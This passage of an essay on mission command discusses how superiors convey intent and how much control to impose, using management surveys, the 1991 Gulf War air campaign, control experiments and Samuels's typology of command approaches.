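Joe's group found it difficult to identify its constraints. Its first list included customers' reluctance to adopt new products and the complexity of the organisation. Bungay would call these difficulties to overcome rather than limits on what the group may do. In his experience, people who are given no boundaries invent stricter ones for themselves.

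Choosing a single objective also means telling some people that theirs was not chosen. Walsh's *A guide to MIT Sloan Management Review's Strategic Agility Project* reports the view of Donald Sull of the MIT Sloan School of Management that a lack of conflict when executives set priorities is usually a sign of failure. The executives have probably kept everyone's priority on the list.

### What a backbrief can catch

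Shattuck's company commanders had all briefed their orders back to their superiors, but most of their responses did not match what their superiors intended. A backbrief on the plan shows whether a subordinate understands the plan, and Shattuck tested the commanders on situations the plan did not cover.

Shattuck and Woods recommend that a superior check a subordinate's understanding of the intent by posing a hypothetical situation and seeing how the subordinate applies the intent to it. Suppose the captain in the hill order reports at 2200 that she will take the summit by 0530 to stop the enemy from firing on the bridge, and will then dig in facing north. She has the purpose right, and the battalion commander could reasonably let her go. But suppose he asks what she will do if she finds the hill empty, and she replies that she will dig in and wait. He now knows that she still thinks of the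 hill as the goal. If the machine guns have left the hill, they may be somewhere else that overlooks the bridge, and he would want her to look for them.

The same question can reveal that she cannot do what he wants. She might answer that she wants to search the ground beyond the hill but has too few working radios to split her company in the dark. The superior then has to change something. Bungay counts this among the benefits of a backbrief, because superiors often see what their direction implies only when they hear a subordinate's plan for it.

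Reluctance is much harder to detect, because a captain who plans to hang back until another company has drawn the enemy's fire can explain the purpose of the attack as well as anyone.

### Managers who cannot name the priorities

Sull and his colleagues have surveyed thousands of managers about how well their companies' intentions are understood. *No One Knows Your Strategy*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a technology company with more than 10,000 employees whose chief executive regularly talked about the same five priorities for two years. In the company's own survey, 97 per cent of senior leaders said they clearly understood the priorities. Like Leggatt's staff officers, they did not know that they had misunderstood. When Sull's team asked them to list the priorities, only a quarter could name three of the five, and a third could not name any.

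Across 124 organisations, 28 per cent of the executives and middle managers responsible for carrying out the strategy could list three of its priorities. Fortune (2015) reported that, in an earlier round of the research, only about a third of more than 11,000 senior managers could name their company's top three goals. Most of the decline in awareness happens near the top. In a typical company, 51 per cent of the top team could list the priorities, compared with 22 per cent of the executives who reported directly to them, and the share fell gradually below that level.

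These are tests of memory, and a manager who cannot recite the list of priorities may still make the right choice between two customers. But managers who cannot name a single priority are hardly using the list to make decisions.

More communication would probably not help. *Strategy Execution Is a Key Performance Indicator* (Low, 2015) reproduces an article by Sull, Rebecca Homkes and Charles Sull about their survey of nearly 8,000 managers in more than 250 companies. Almost 90 per cent of the middle managers thought that top leaders communicated the strategy often enough. When asked what made the strategy hard to understand, they were four times more likely to blame the number of priorities and initiatives than unclear communication. One technology company had given its managers a strategy, a separate list of 11 corporate priorities and a dictionary of 21 new terms.

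In the survey that *No One Knows Your Strategy* describes, the best predictor of alignment out of 69 items was how consistently managers explained why their team's goals mattered to the team and to the company. This is only a correlation, and companies whose managers explain things well may also do many other things well. It is still the best support in these surveys for Bungay's insistence on explaining the purpose.

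### Coordination between departments

Bungay's model is mostly vertical. Each level takes the "what" of the level above as its own "why", so everyone can trace a task up to the company's strategy. Sull, Homkes and Sull argue that most companies already manage vertical alignment fairly well. More than 80 per cent of managers said that their goals were few, specific and measurable and that they had the funds to achieve them. 84 per cent said they could rely on their boss and their direct reports all or most of the time.

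Managers found other departments much less reliable. Only 9 per cent could rely on colleagues in other functions and units all the time, and about half could do so most of the time. Managers were three times more likely to miss a commitment because another unit had not supported them than because their own team had failed.

Some of this is surely people blaming others, since a manager sees her own team's difficulties but only the other team's missed deadline. When asked for the greatest obstacle to carrying out strategy, more managers chose failure to align (40 per cent) than failure to coordinate (30 per cent). Trevor (2026) reports in *What Leaders Get Wrong About Strategic Alignment* that fewer than one in seven of 400 executives considered their organisation well aligned, though his definition also covers whether its capabilities, culture and systems fit together. The surveys show that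 coordination is a large part of the problem, but they don't show that companies have solved vertical alignment, especially when so few managers can name the priorities.

The two results may be connected, since the team that its own boss finds reliable is also the "other unit" that colleagues complain about. This can happen when people put their boss's goals first and help other units when they have time. Companies reward that behaviour. In hiring, promotion and non-financial recognition, past performance was two or three times more likely to count than a record of collaboration. Only 20 per cent of managers thought their company would deal promptly with someone who met his own targets but would not work with other units. Such a person may fully understand the company's intent and still do better by ignoring part of it.

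Incentives also discourage the initiative that intent-based orders call for. Half the managers believed their careers would suffer if they tried something new and failed, so they had good reason to keep following their instructions even after events had made them outdated.

People who are willing to act on the intent can still fail to coordinate with each other. A company with ten departments has ten reporting lines to its chief executive but 45 pairs of departments, and passing intents down the hierarchy covers only the reporting lines. Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in the Sinai campaign of 1956, gave his commanders a clear objective, to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours, and a great deal of freedom. They failed to coordinate their movements, and at one point a brigade looked on while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of strong control.

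The managers in Sull's study also wanted more control of this kind. More than half wanted more structure in coordinating between units, twice as many as wanted more structure in setting objectives. Most of their companies already had committees, service agreements or project offices to do this, but only 20 per cent of managers thought these worked well all or most of the time.

Bungay's own answer is to have subordinates give their backbriefs together, so that their superior can look for gaps and overlaps between the plans. In the hill example, the captain might say that if she finds the summit empty, she will send a platoon along the ridge to look for the guns. The commander of A Company can then tell her that he plans to fire on that ridge until 0530.

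## The effects gap: controls, feedback and local adaptation

People can carry out an order exactly and still not get the result their commander expected. In 1991 coalition aircraft disabled more than 90 per cent of Iraq's oil-refining capacity with only a small number of precise strikes. The planners wanted to cut the flow of fuel to the Iraqi army, but according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), the strikes had no significant military result. Most Iraqi troops in Kuwait sat in fixed positions, used little fuel and could draw on Kuwaiti stocks. The ground war lasted a hundred hours, and these troops probably had enough diesel for weeks.

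The survey still calls the strikes prudent, because nobody knew in January how long the war would last, and the refineries would have mattered in a long war.

### Why effects differ from expectations

Every plan depends on a theory about what its actions will cause. Suppose a shop cuts its prices by 10 per cent because its managers expect to sell 20 per cent more, which would raise revenue by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). The staff change every label on time. But a competitor, which the managers had left out of their theory, matches the cut, so the shop sells only 2 per cent more and its revenue falls by about 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918).

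Small differences can also grow. Suppose a company launches a product with 100 customers and each group of new customers recruits the next. If each customer brings in 1.1 others on average, the tenth group after the launch will have about 259 people. If the average is 0.9, it will have about 35. The company could hardly tell these two cases apart from a trial with 20 customers, who would bring in about 22 new customers in the first case and 18 in the second.

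The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of such surprises in his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". The first cause he gave was ignorance, including cases where people could learn more but don't have the time. The second was error, and he thought people were especially prone to assume that whatever worked before would work again. Another was what he called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they ignore the action's other effects.

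People may also ignore consequences because their basic values require the action. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which produced wealth that undermined the self-denial. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes. Marx predicted that workers would become poorer, and Merton argued that the prediction encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend.

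More information helps with ignorance and some kinds of error, but it does much less for someone who knows about the side effects and is too eager to care. Merton also pointed out that unforeseen consequences are not always unwelcome, so an executor may find opportunities as well as problems.

### The bombing of Iraq's nuclear programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. Iraq did not rebuild it. As Watts describes, the Iraqis concluded that any reactor large enough for the purpose would be just as easy to hit, so they switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. They pursued three enrichment methods in parallel, spread the work over many sites, deceived international inspectors and built decoy facilities. Although the raid destroyed the reactor, it led Iraq to build a programme that bombers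 would struggle to find.

Ten years later the coalition set out to destroy that programme from the air. Its target list of 16 January 1991 included two nuclear sites, the large complex at Al Tuwaitha and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war the list had grown to eight nuclear sites, and American intelligence judged that five were destroyed, two damaged and one still operational. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, later reported that wartime assessments had counted 16 of 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites as destroyed.

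UN inspectors then searched Iraq on the ground, and by October 1991 they had found 21 facilities involved in the nuclear programme alone. The coalition had not understood what several of them were for. Aircraft had bombed an enrichment plant at Ash Sharqat because planners suspected that missiles were made there. Planners added Al Atheer, where Iraqi scientists were designing the bomb, to the target list only in the last days of the war. After the bombing began, the Iraqis also moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of known installations and into nearby fields.

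The bombing stopped work and caused considerable damage, but the U.S. Air Force's survey concludes that it only "inconvenienced" Iraq's plans for a nuclear weapon. Watts largely agrees, but he headed the task force responsible for that part of the survey, so the two conclusions are not independent. The inspectors' count is stronger evidence because they could walk through the buildings.

The wartime assessment measured damage to the known targets, while the objective concerned the whole programme. If every site is counted equally, which is crude, the five sites hit were 63 per cent of the eight known targets but only 24 per cent of the 21 sites that inspectors found, assuming all five were among them. More accurate bombing of the known targets could have raised the first figure to 100 per cent, but the second to no more than 38 per cent.

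This effects gap came from a knowledge gap. The pilots attacked the targets their planners chose, and the bombing fell short mainly because the planners did not know what the programme consisted of. Closer control over the pilots would only have put more bombs on the same eight sites. Freedom to adapt would not have helped much either, since a pilot over Al Tuwaitha could not have discovered an enrichment plant somewhere else.

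The survey doubts that any intelligence service could have learned during the war everything that inspectors later learned from months of repeated, intrusive visits. But it also faults the planners' thinking, because they apparently never asked how far Iraqi concealment might defeat even precise bombing. They knew what had happened to Osirak and could have asked what Iraq would learn from it. The target list also grew from two sites to eight in six weeks, and important sites were still turning up at the end, which was a warning that there were probably more to find.

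### Waiting for approval

When results disappoint, superiors can intervene or let their subordinates respond. Samuels treats this choice as one of the main differences between systems of command. If superiors intervene, a subordinate usually has to report what has happened and wait for new instructions, and both the report and the instructions can be out of date by the time they arrive.

Suppose that in any hour there is a 0.2 chance that conditions change enough to make an instruction wrong, whatever happened in earlier hours. The instruction remains valid for one hour with probability 0.8 and for four hours with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If approval takes four hours, the approved instruction is therefore out of date when it arrives with probability:

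1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

If approval takes one hour, the probability is only 0.2. As with reports, the rate of change matters as much as the delay:

| Chance of a change each hour | Out of date after one hour | Out of date after four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Local adaptation is not always better than waiting for an instruction that may be out of date, because the person on the spot can be wrong too. Suppose headquarters chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time if nothing changes, while a subordinate who acts immediately is right 70 per cent of the time. If conditions have a 20 per cent chance of changing each hour, headquarters' instruction is right 76 per cent of the time after one hour (0.95 × 0.8) but only 39 per cent after four. The subordinate should therefore wait if approval takes one hour but not if it takes four. Waiting and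 acting immediately are equally good when approval takes about an hour and twenty minutes. If the chance of change is only 2 per cent an hour, even a four-hour wait is better, because the instruction is still right 88 per cent of the time.

The delay also tends to increase as control gets tighter. If ten units each send a commander one request an hour and each request takes him ten minutes to decide, he receives a hundred minutes of work every hour. After three hours he has a two-hour backlog. He can delegate, decide carelessly or let the units wait.

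The comparison assumes that someone knows how reliable each side's judgement is. Samuels points out that commanders and subordinates easily misjudge both their own knowledge and each other's. In *restrictive control*, one of the command systems he describes, superiors know less than their subordinates but intervene as if they knew more. He thinks it may arise when a small professional army expands rapidly, as the British Army did in 1914–16. Even a well-informed headquarters can end up in this position when events move on. General Schwarzkopf's did when it lost track of some of its units near the end of the 1991 ground war.

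### The hidden costs of control

Control can also reduce effort. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in a laboratory game, reported in "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006). They paired participants anonymously as a principal and an agent. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received twice that number. Before the transfer, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice entirely to the agent. Agents stated what they would give in each case before they knew which the principal had chosen.

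When the minimum was 10, agents gave an average of 23.0 points if the principal left them free and 17.5 if he imposed it, so the principal earned 46 points without control and 35 with it. With a minimum of 5, the averages were 25.1 and 12.2. With a minimum of 20, they were nearly equal, because the higher minimum made selfish agents give enough to offset what the others held back. A principal who expected pure selfishness should always impose the minimum, since a selfish agent would give exactly that if controlled and nothing if free. But about seven in ten principals who could have imposed the minimum of 10 did not.

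In another version, the experimenters set the minimum themselves, and agents gave more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. The agents apparently minded the principal's distrust more than the minimum itself.

Later experiments found weaker effects. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants. Some agents again gave less under control, but usually not enough to make control significantly less effective overall. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from different countries as mixed. They suggest that a country's institutions might affect how people react to control, though systematic evidence was lacking. It seems safe to conclude that control leads some people to give less, but the size of this effect varies too much to assume that it outweighs the benefits of control.

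The game also differs greatly from work in a battalion or a sales office. Each point had a known effect, nothing changed while people were deciding, and the agent knew nothing that the principal did not. The game therefore had no effects gap and measured only how willing people were to help. Its participants were strangers who risked small sums, while soldiers know their commander, expect orders and may die carrying them out. Soldiers might resent distrust more from someone they know, or might accept control because it comes with the job.

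The experiments are more useful for deciding what kind of control to impose. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in "Legitimacy of Control" (2011) that the hidden costs were lower when a minimum did not single out one agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned. The railway boundary in the hill order is a limit of this kind. It exists because A Company will be firing there, and it implies nothing about the captain's character. Requiring her to radio for permission before each change of route would suggest that the commander doubted her judgement.

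### Feedback for the person on the spot

Local adaptation depends on the executor noticing that something has gone wrong. The repair formula for long plans assumes that executors notice every failure. If they can repair 80 per cent of the failures they notice but notice only half, they repair 40 per cent of all failures.

The 1991 air campaign had trouble with such feedback even though it had excellent cameras. Aircrews reported destroying around eighty of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. American estimates before the war put the total in the mid-thirties, and Iraq later admitted to nineteen. The U.S. Air Force's survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single one. A commander who relied on the reported kills would have believed that the threat was gone. The hunt may still have done some good by forcing the launch crews to hide, since Iraq fired about 35 per cent fewer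 missiles each week than it had against Iranian cities in 1988.

Most wartime estimates of Iraq's electricity supply were wrong in the other direction, understating how quickly the country was losing power. The manager of the power station at Nasiriyah disconnected it from the grid and stopped work on 19 January, although the bombs had not done enough damage to force him to. Planners needed to know whether stations were still supplying power, but analysts looked for damage in photographs and could not easily detect a decision like his. Aircraft went back to many stations largely because nobody could confirm that the first attacks had worked.

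Prompt feedback can mislead people as well, if they respond to every fluctuation. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming used to demonstrate this by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target and moving the funnel after each miss. A mortar crew can make the same mistake. If their aim is correct, their rounds might still scatter around the target with a standard deviation of 50 metres. If they shift their aim after every round to correct for the full miss, each round's error combines its own random error with the previous round's. The standard deviation rises to about 71 metres (50 × √2), so the crew would be more accurate if they didn't adjust their aim.

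If their aim really is off by *b* metres, correcting it after one round changes the average squared error from *b*² + 50² to 2 × 50², so the correction helps only if *b* is more than 50. Correcting by the average miss of four rounds would give a standard deviation of about 56 metres, but the target might move while they fired the extra rounds.

The risk of reacting to chance should worry both Bungay's critics and his supporters. A head office that reviews sales fortnightly instead of monthly has fewer sales in each set of figures, so more of what it reacts to is chance. A branch manager who decides on her own to change prices after every slow Tuesday makes the same mistake.

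### Effects that spread or cannot be undone

The executor may get accurate feedback about immediate effects and none about the rest. President George H. W. Bush wanted to limit lasting damage to Iraq's economy, so the air planners meant to attack power stations' switching yards and control buildings, which Iraq could repair fairly quickly, and spare the generator halls. In the first week or so, many crews hit the halls anyway. The planners had targeted most of Iraq's 25 major stations but often left the exact aiming points to other officers, including those in the flying units, and the halls were the most obvious things to aim at.

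Hitting the hall would have looked like success to a pilot, who could see that the station had stopped working but not how long it would take to rebuild. The units were not entirely to blame, because General Glosson's memorandum on aiming points did not reach all of them until early February. Until it arrived, they were free to choose aiming points without knowing the limit that mattered most to the president.

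Some boundaries therefore have to cover actions that nobody can reverse. Suppose our captain, now holding the hill, sees that she could stop an enemy counterattack by blowing up the bridge two kilometres upstream, but does not know that the battalion is on its way there. Suppose also that blowing up the bridge gains 10 points if the battalion doesn't need it and loses 200 if it does. If she judges correctly nine times in ten, the expected value is −11 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200), so she should ask first. If she could instead block the bridge with a truck that can be moved later, a mistake might lose only 5 points, and she should go ahead.

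Other boundaries have to protect a neighbour's plan. In the 1991 ground offensive, the US Marines were to attack towards Kuwait City and hold the Iraqis' attention while two army corps swung round from the west to destroy the Republican Guard. The army expected this "left hook" to take seven to ten days. After fighting at Khafji in late January, the Marines realised that the Iraqis were weaker than expected and replanned their attack to reach the city within three days. As Watts describes, their new timetable conflicted badly with that of the army, whose heavy units initially still planned to start a day after them.

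The Marines' attack went so well that by 0840 on the first morning Schwarzkopf was receiving reports of demolitions in Kuwait City, a sign that the Iraqis were preparing to leave. He moved the heavy units' attack up to that afternoon. The commander of VII Corps then halted for the night. The Iraqis began a general withdrawal the following night, and much of the Republican Guard escaped.

The Marines made a sensible change for their own sector, but it helped drive the Iraqis out before the army could cut them off. Watts also points to bad weather, poor coordination between air and ground forces, and army commanders' belief that the Iraqis would stand and fight as causes of the escape. The Marines changed their plan before the offensive, so there was time to reschedule the left hook. A boundary on pace could have forced the two services to discuss the timing, for example by requiring the Marines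 to consult the army before planning to reach the city in less than a week.

Such boundaries reduce the executor's freedom, so a commander who writes one for every possible side effect ends up with a detailed order. They are most useful where the damage would be permanent or fall on people the executor cannot see. Within these boundaries, the executor can try something, watch the result and try again.

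### When the intent has to go back

Sometimes the evidence suggests that the intent itself is wrong, so changing the method will not help. If Joe's product group in Asia delivers on time but the company's market share keeps falling, the group's engineers would do better to tell the managers who approved the plan that faster delivery is not protecting market share than to work even faster.

Subordinates also have to go back to the commander when two of his purposes conflict. The coalition wanted to liberate Kuwait and to destroy the Republican Guard. A fast attack on the city helped with the first and made the second harder, and no Marine officer could decide alone how much of one to give up for the other. Subordinates also have to go back to him when success would mean far greater losses than he could have had in mind, as when the captain would lose half her company taking the hill.

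Agreeing on the signs beforehand helps, because people who have worked hard on a plan tend to give it more time. Joe's group could set a date, such as the end of September, by which the share must have stopped falling. The coalition's planners could have decided that if their list of nuclear sites doubled, they would tell their political leaders that bombing alone might not be enough. The coalition later achieved its purpose of limiting Iraq's threat to its neighbours through inspections imposed after the war, which no air commander could have ordered.

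Checking with the author of an intent takes time, and the approval calculation also applies here, whether the executor is a captain or an AI agent stopped at a checkpoint. The executor needs to know what to do while waiting. If the captain finds the hill empty and cannot reach the battalion, she can send a platoon to look for the guns, since she can recall it when the answer comes.

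## When detailed orders work better, and when intent does

People often treat friction as the whole case for intent-based orders. The US Army reasons in its manual that friction and unforeseeable events make every operation uncertain, so commanders need an approach that accepts uncertainty and does not try to impose perfect order. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Nobody can remove friction, so some events will not fit the orders.
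2. When that happens, the executor usually knows more about the local situation than the superior does.
3. The executor is able and willing to serve the superior's intent.
4. The executor's mistakes, and any loss of coordination, do less harm than the delay and rigidity of detailed orders.

If all four are true, the superior should state an intent and leave the method to the executor.

The manual includes the premise about local knowledge in the same passage, but it is easy to accept friction and forget the rest. William DePuy, an American general who later shaped the army's 1976 operations manual, came out of the Second World War believing that American troops needed detailed orders and close supervision. Samuels quotes his view that they were "inherently reluctant to take risks" and too poorly trained to take charge without orders. DePuy could therefore accept everything Clausewitz wrote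 about friction and still reject intent-based orders.

A simple inequality shows how the premises fit together. Let *s* be the chance of an event that the orders did not allow for, and *h* the share of such events that headquarters can deal with in time. A detailed order then fails with probability *s*(1 − *h*). Let *m* be the chance that an executor who is free to choose the method chooses badly, and *c* the loss from poor coordination, as a fraction of what success is worth. Intent-based orders do better if:

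m + c < s(1 − h)

Friction guarantees only that *s* is greater than zero. Suppose *s* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.25, so the right-hand side is 0.3. A well-trained company might have an *m* of 0.1 and a *c* of 0.05, which favours intent. If the company consists of recruits and *m* is 0.4, detailed orders are better. They are also better if the trained company has to cross a minefield in step with two others, which might raise *c* to 0.3. If headquarters can see the ground and reach the company within minutes, *h* might be 0.9. The right-hand side then falls to 0.04, and detailed orders are better even for the trained company with a *c* of 0.05.

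### Where each premise fails

A detailed plan can last in war when surprises are rare enough, though they never stop entirely. *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* (Miller, 2026) cites the security scholar Ryan Grauer, who argues that centralised command suits armies whose tactical situation changes slowly.

A commander may deliberately tell subordinates less than headquarters knows. Samuels gives the example of an attack that depends on surprise. Limiting how many people know the plan makes a leak less likely, but officers who don't know the plan can't adapt it sensibly.

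Armies often lack ability at the start of a big war. The German volunteers who fought at Langemarck in October 1914 had two months' training and could do little more than charge in a mass. The American officer corps grew thirtyfold in the two years to 1943.

Intent-based orders also require officers who are willing to follow their commander's intent, and some of the German army's most senior officers were not. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the historian David Stahel describes generals in the Second World War who did what they preferred and claimed to be following their orders "to destroy the enemy". The historian Marco Sigg, whose research Stahel summarises, blames ambition, rivalry, resentment of superiors and a habit of overestimating what an attack could achieve, none of which more training in tactics would have fixed.

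Mistakes and poor coordination matter most where one error can ruin everything. The Australian Defence Force's command manual, *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024), gives tense confrontations between states and offensive cyber operations as examples. It also describes Lieutenant General John Monash's mid-1918 attack on the French village of Hamel, which combined infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft in a new way and made close coordination essential. Monash wanted the tanks to lead, but his subordinates preferred infantry advancing behind a moving barrage, with tanks in support. He accepted their plan because he thought either could work and people would try harder at their own.

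After that he allowed no variation. He visited battalion commanders three levels below him to check that they understood their parts, and he insisted that everyone keep to one set of orders once the fighting began. The corps took the village and the high ground around it in 93 minutes.

The manual presents the planning as mission command and the execution as its opposite. But helping to write a detailed order, as Monash's subordinates did, is different from being free to depart from it. Detail also suited this battle unusually well, because the infantry walked close behind their own shells and would have been in danger if anyone had improvised. The attack also ended in an hour and a half, which gave the enemy little time to upset the timetable.

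Another Australian article, *‘Anything but simple and clear cut’ (Mission Command response)*, adds military operations at home to the list. An armed patrol in an Australian town has to comply with state and federal law and with strict rules on using force, and a hostile group could exploit one soldier's mistake. This is a good argument for setting many boundaries but a weaker one for dictating the method, because a patrol leader who obeys the law can still decide which street to watch. Handling prisoners is different because the law prescribes much of the procedure.

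### Samuels's eight command approaches

Samuels turns Bungay's three gaps into three questions. Who knows more about the local situation, the superior or the subordinates? Should subordinates use their initiative or follow orders? Will the superior intervene when events turn out differently from what he intended? Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations. Samuels calls the one closest to mission command *directive command*, partly to separate the theoretical type from the doctrine that armies profess.

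| Who knows more | Subordinates should | Superior intervenes | Samuels's name | When it fits, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinates | Use initiative | No | Directive command | Fits trained and willing subordinates |
| Subordinates | Follow orders | Yes | Restrictive control | Fits subordinates who cannot yet use initiative well |
| Superior | Use initiative | Yes | Directive control | Fits a commander who is at the critical point himself |
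| Superior | Follow orders | Yes | Logistic control | Fits a commander who knows more and can predict results |
| Subordinates | Use initiative | Yes | Enthusiastic amateur | Fails because he hinders competent people who know more |
| Subordinates | Follow orders | No | Detached control | Fails because nobody may correct badly informed orders |
| Superior | Use initiative | No | Umpiring | Fails because he does not use or share what he knows |
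| Superior | Follow orders | No | Neglected control | Fails because he lets subordinates struggle with orders he could correct |

Samuels calls the last four dysfunctional whatever the nature of war. He thinks commanders usually fall into them by accident, and he suspects that modern Western armies may often practise detached control, regardless of their intentions.

A commander can choose whether to permit initiative and whether to intervene, but he can only judge who knows more. If he judges wrongly, his approach belongs in a different row of the table from the one he intended. If he tries logistic control but knows less than he thinks, he is practising restrictive control. If he trusts his subordinates so much that he overlooks the times when he does know more, he is umpiring.

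A broken radio can have the same effect as a wrong judgement. Nobody had chosen detached control, but it resulted when the captain's radio failed. The battalion commander could no longer correct the detailed order for the hill, and the captain had no permission to improve on it.

Samuels rates directive control as the most effective of the four workable approaches and restrictive control as the least, mainly because of how quickly each lets an army decide and act. He relies on a statistical analysis by Jim Storr, a former writer of British military doctrine. In that analysis, a side that makes decisions twice as fast as its enemy is almost certain to win, even if its decisions are worse, provided they meet a minimum standard. Raw troops' decisions may not meet that standard, so a commander who has such troops can't get the benefits of directive control just by preferring it. Samuels accepts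 that none of the four approaches is best in all circumstances.

### Closing one gap and widening another

His most useful point is about orders with the wrong amount of detail. Suppose the battalion commander tells the captain only to "help the battalion across the river". She might take the hill, guard the near bank or look for boats. All of these would help, but the commander wanted her to take the hill, so his vague order has widened the alignment gap.

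Now suppose he dictates every step and she obeys exactly. The detail closes the alignment gap but widens the effects gap, because if the eastern track turns out to be mined, her company will do what he ordered and still not reach the summit.

The right amount of detail depends on who receives the order. An instruction that is too vague for recruits may still be detailed enough to insult veterans. Samuels also describes how soldiers who must always follow detailed orders never learn to act without them, and so go on needing them. Their commander may get so used to writing such orders that he doesn't notice when his soldiers have become reliable.

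Some commanders give poor guidance and then exert too much control. *Paying the Mission Command Bill (Mission Command response)*, a 2025 article in the Australian Army's journal, quotes the officer Rupert Hoskin on superiors who think that staying out of the way is a virtue in itself. They work out what they wanted only after the subordinate goes wrong, and then have to take tight control, "leaving all parties disgruntled". Hoskin would rather let people make their mistakes in the backbrief, where a mistake doesn't waste fuel or lose soldiers.

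### Moltke, the New Armies and Guderian

Samuels illustrates logistic control with an example from Moltke. In August 1870, during the war with France and a year after issuing guidance that left the method to subordinates, Moltke bypassed two army commanders and sent detailed orders directly to several corps. He knew the road network and where all the formations were. Each corps commander knew much less about the others, so if they had all used their initiative, they would have blocked the roads. Moltke's rule about what belongs in an order allowed this, because the corps commanders could not work out their routes for themselves.

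Britain's New Armies of 1915 are his example of restrictive control. Lord Kitchener had raised them from volunteers at the outbreak of war, with hardly any regular officers. In the 21st Division, every battalion commander and 14 other officers had come out of retirement, and all the other officers were newly commissioned. Senior commanders concluded, probably rightly, that such formations could at first manage only the simplest manoeuvres on detailed orders.

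Insisting on detailed orders did harm at Thiepval on 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme. A brigade of the 36th (Ulster) Division made significant gains, and all three divisional commanders in the corps asked the corps commander to commit his reserve there. He refused because he wanted more information before writing detailed orders for troops whose ability he doubted. German counterattacks retook the ground, and the British did not capture Thiepval until 27 September. His doubts about the soldiers may have been reasonable, but three generals closer to the fighting had given him the same advice.

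Samuels illustrates directive control with the events of 14 May 1940, when the German breakthrough in the Ardennes was most vulnerable. General Heinz Guderian, commanding a panzer corps, visited the forward regiments of his divisions, and the army group commander, Gerd von Rundstedt, then visited him. Both men went two levels down to see the situation for themselves and urge the troops on, while relying on their subordinates' initiative.

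Samuels's source for this is Guderian's memoir. Stahel treats the panzer generals of 1940 and 1941 as the best-known examples of commanders who used their freedom to pursue their own plans, so the same campaign can illustrate both a great strength and a serious weakness of German command.

Samuels's cases were chosen to illustrate a typology, so they make each approach easy to picture but don't show how often it works. He does not count the times when a commander knew more, gave detailed orders and still failed, or when trained subordinates used their initiative and got in each other's way. He bases his conclusion that directive command should be the default on his argument that war is chaotic, not on a comparison of results.

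The yes-or-no questions have limits too. Samuels says each stands for a spectrum. Also, "who knows more" rarely has one answer. In the hill example, the battalion commander knows more about A Company's fire, and the captain knows more about the slope in front of her. It makes more sense to ask who knows more about the fact a particular decision depends on, and the answer can differ from line to line within the same order.

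### Why armies do not practise what they teach

Even the German army used Auftragstaktik less than its reputation suggests. Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found that junior commanders rarely acted without consulting their superiors. Improved radios and leading from the front let senior officers direct subordinates closely. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%."

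The figures look like a rule of thumb, and Sigg's divisions spent most of their time defending on the Eastern Front. An officer who keeps to his mission can still be free to choose how to carry it out, so 95 per cent adherence does not mean that 95 per cent of orders were detailed. Still, it is hard to credit German victories to constant improvisation by junior officers if they improvised so rarely.

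Some evidence suggests a similar gap between doctrine and practice in the US Army. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, reviews Gary Klein's analysis of 35 intent statements from American brigade and battalion exercises. Officers were supposed to understand the plan two levels up, but only eight of the statements gave the higher command's purpose. More than a third of the content across all the statements was about the plan, which the orders already set out elsewhere. Klein suspected that the exercises were partly responsible, since no division or corps took part and brigades may have had no purpose from above to pass on.

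Stewart also reports a survey that asked 30 British and 30 American officers what mattered most to them as commanders. More than 80 per cent of the British chose the higher commander's intent and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent and about 30 per cent chose the task. The samples are small, and officers may act differently from how they answer a questionnaire.

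Blame is probably the most important reason for the distance. Storr argues that if a subordinate's mistake can badly hurt the commander, the commander will keep control himself. Suppose detailed orders fail 20 per cent of the time and intent-based orders 15 per cent. Suppose also that the commander loses 10 points of reputation for a failure when he kept control, but 20 when he "let" a subordinate get it wrong. His expected loss is then 2 points with detailed orders (0.2 × 10) and 3 with intent (0.15 × 20), so detailed orders are safer for his career even though they fail more often.

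Storr argues that armies should openly support anyone who makes a well-intentioned mistake. Samuels agrees but doubts that politicians and the press will always allow it. Under the Australian manual, commanders should treat a subordinate's honest error as a chance to learn, but they are also accountable for almost everything that happens under their command, with penalties up to dismissal and trial. A commander who forgives a subordinate's mistake may therefore be punished for it himself.

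American leaders have recognised the problem but not solved it. The Dignified Rant's *Letting Leaders Learn From Mistakes* (2025), a blog post, quotes Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, on ending a "zero defect command culture" in which officers "execute not to lose instead of to win". Before officers trust this stated policy, they will probably wait to see what happens to the first few people who make honest mistakes.

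Habits formed in garrison also affect whether intent-based orders work. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a review of 52 student papers on mission command, which identified garrison bureaucracy as one of the obstacles. Leaders tend to ignore the principles there, and War Room adds that soldiers therefore do not learn to expect them. A captain who needs permission for a training run is unlikely to act boldly on operations. Subordinates can also want detailed orders themselves. Stewart points out that people tend to prefer precise direction when the risks are high, unless they have been trained otherwise.

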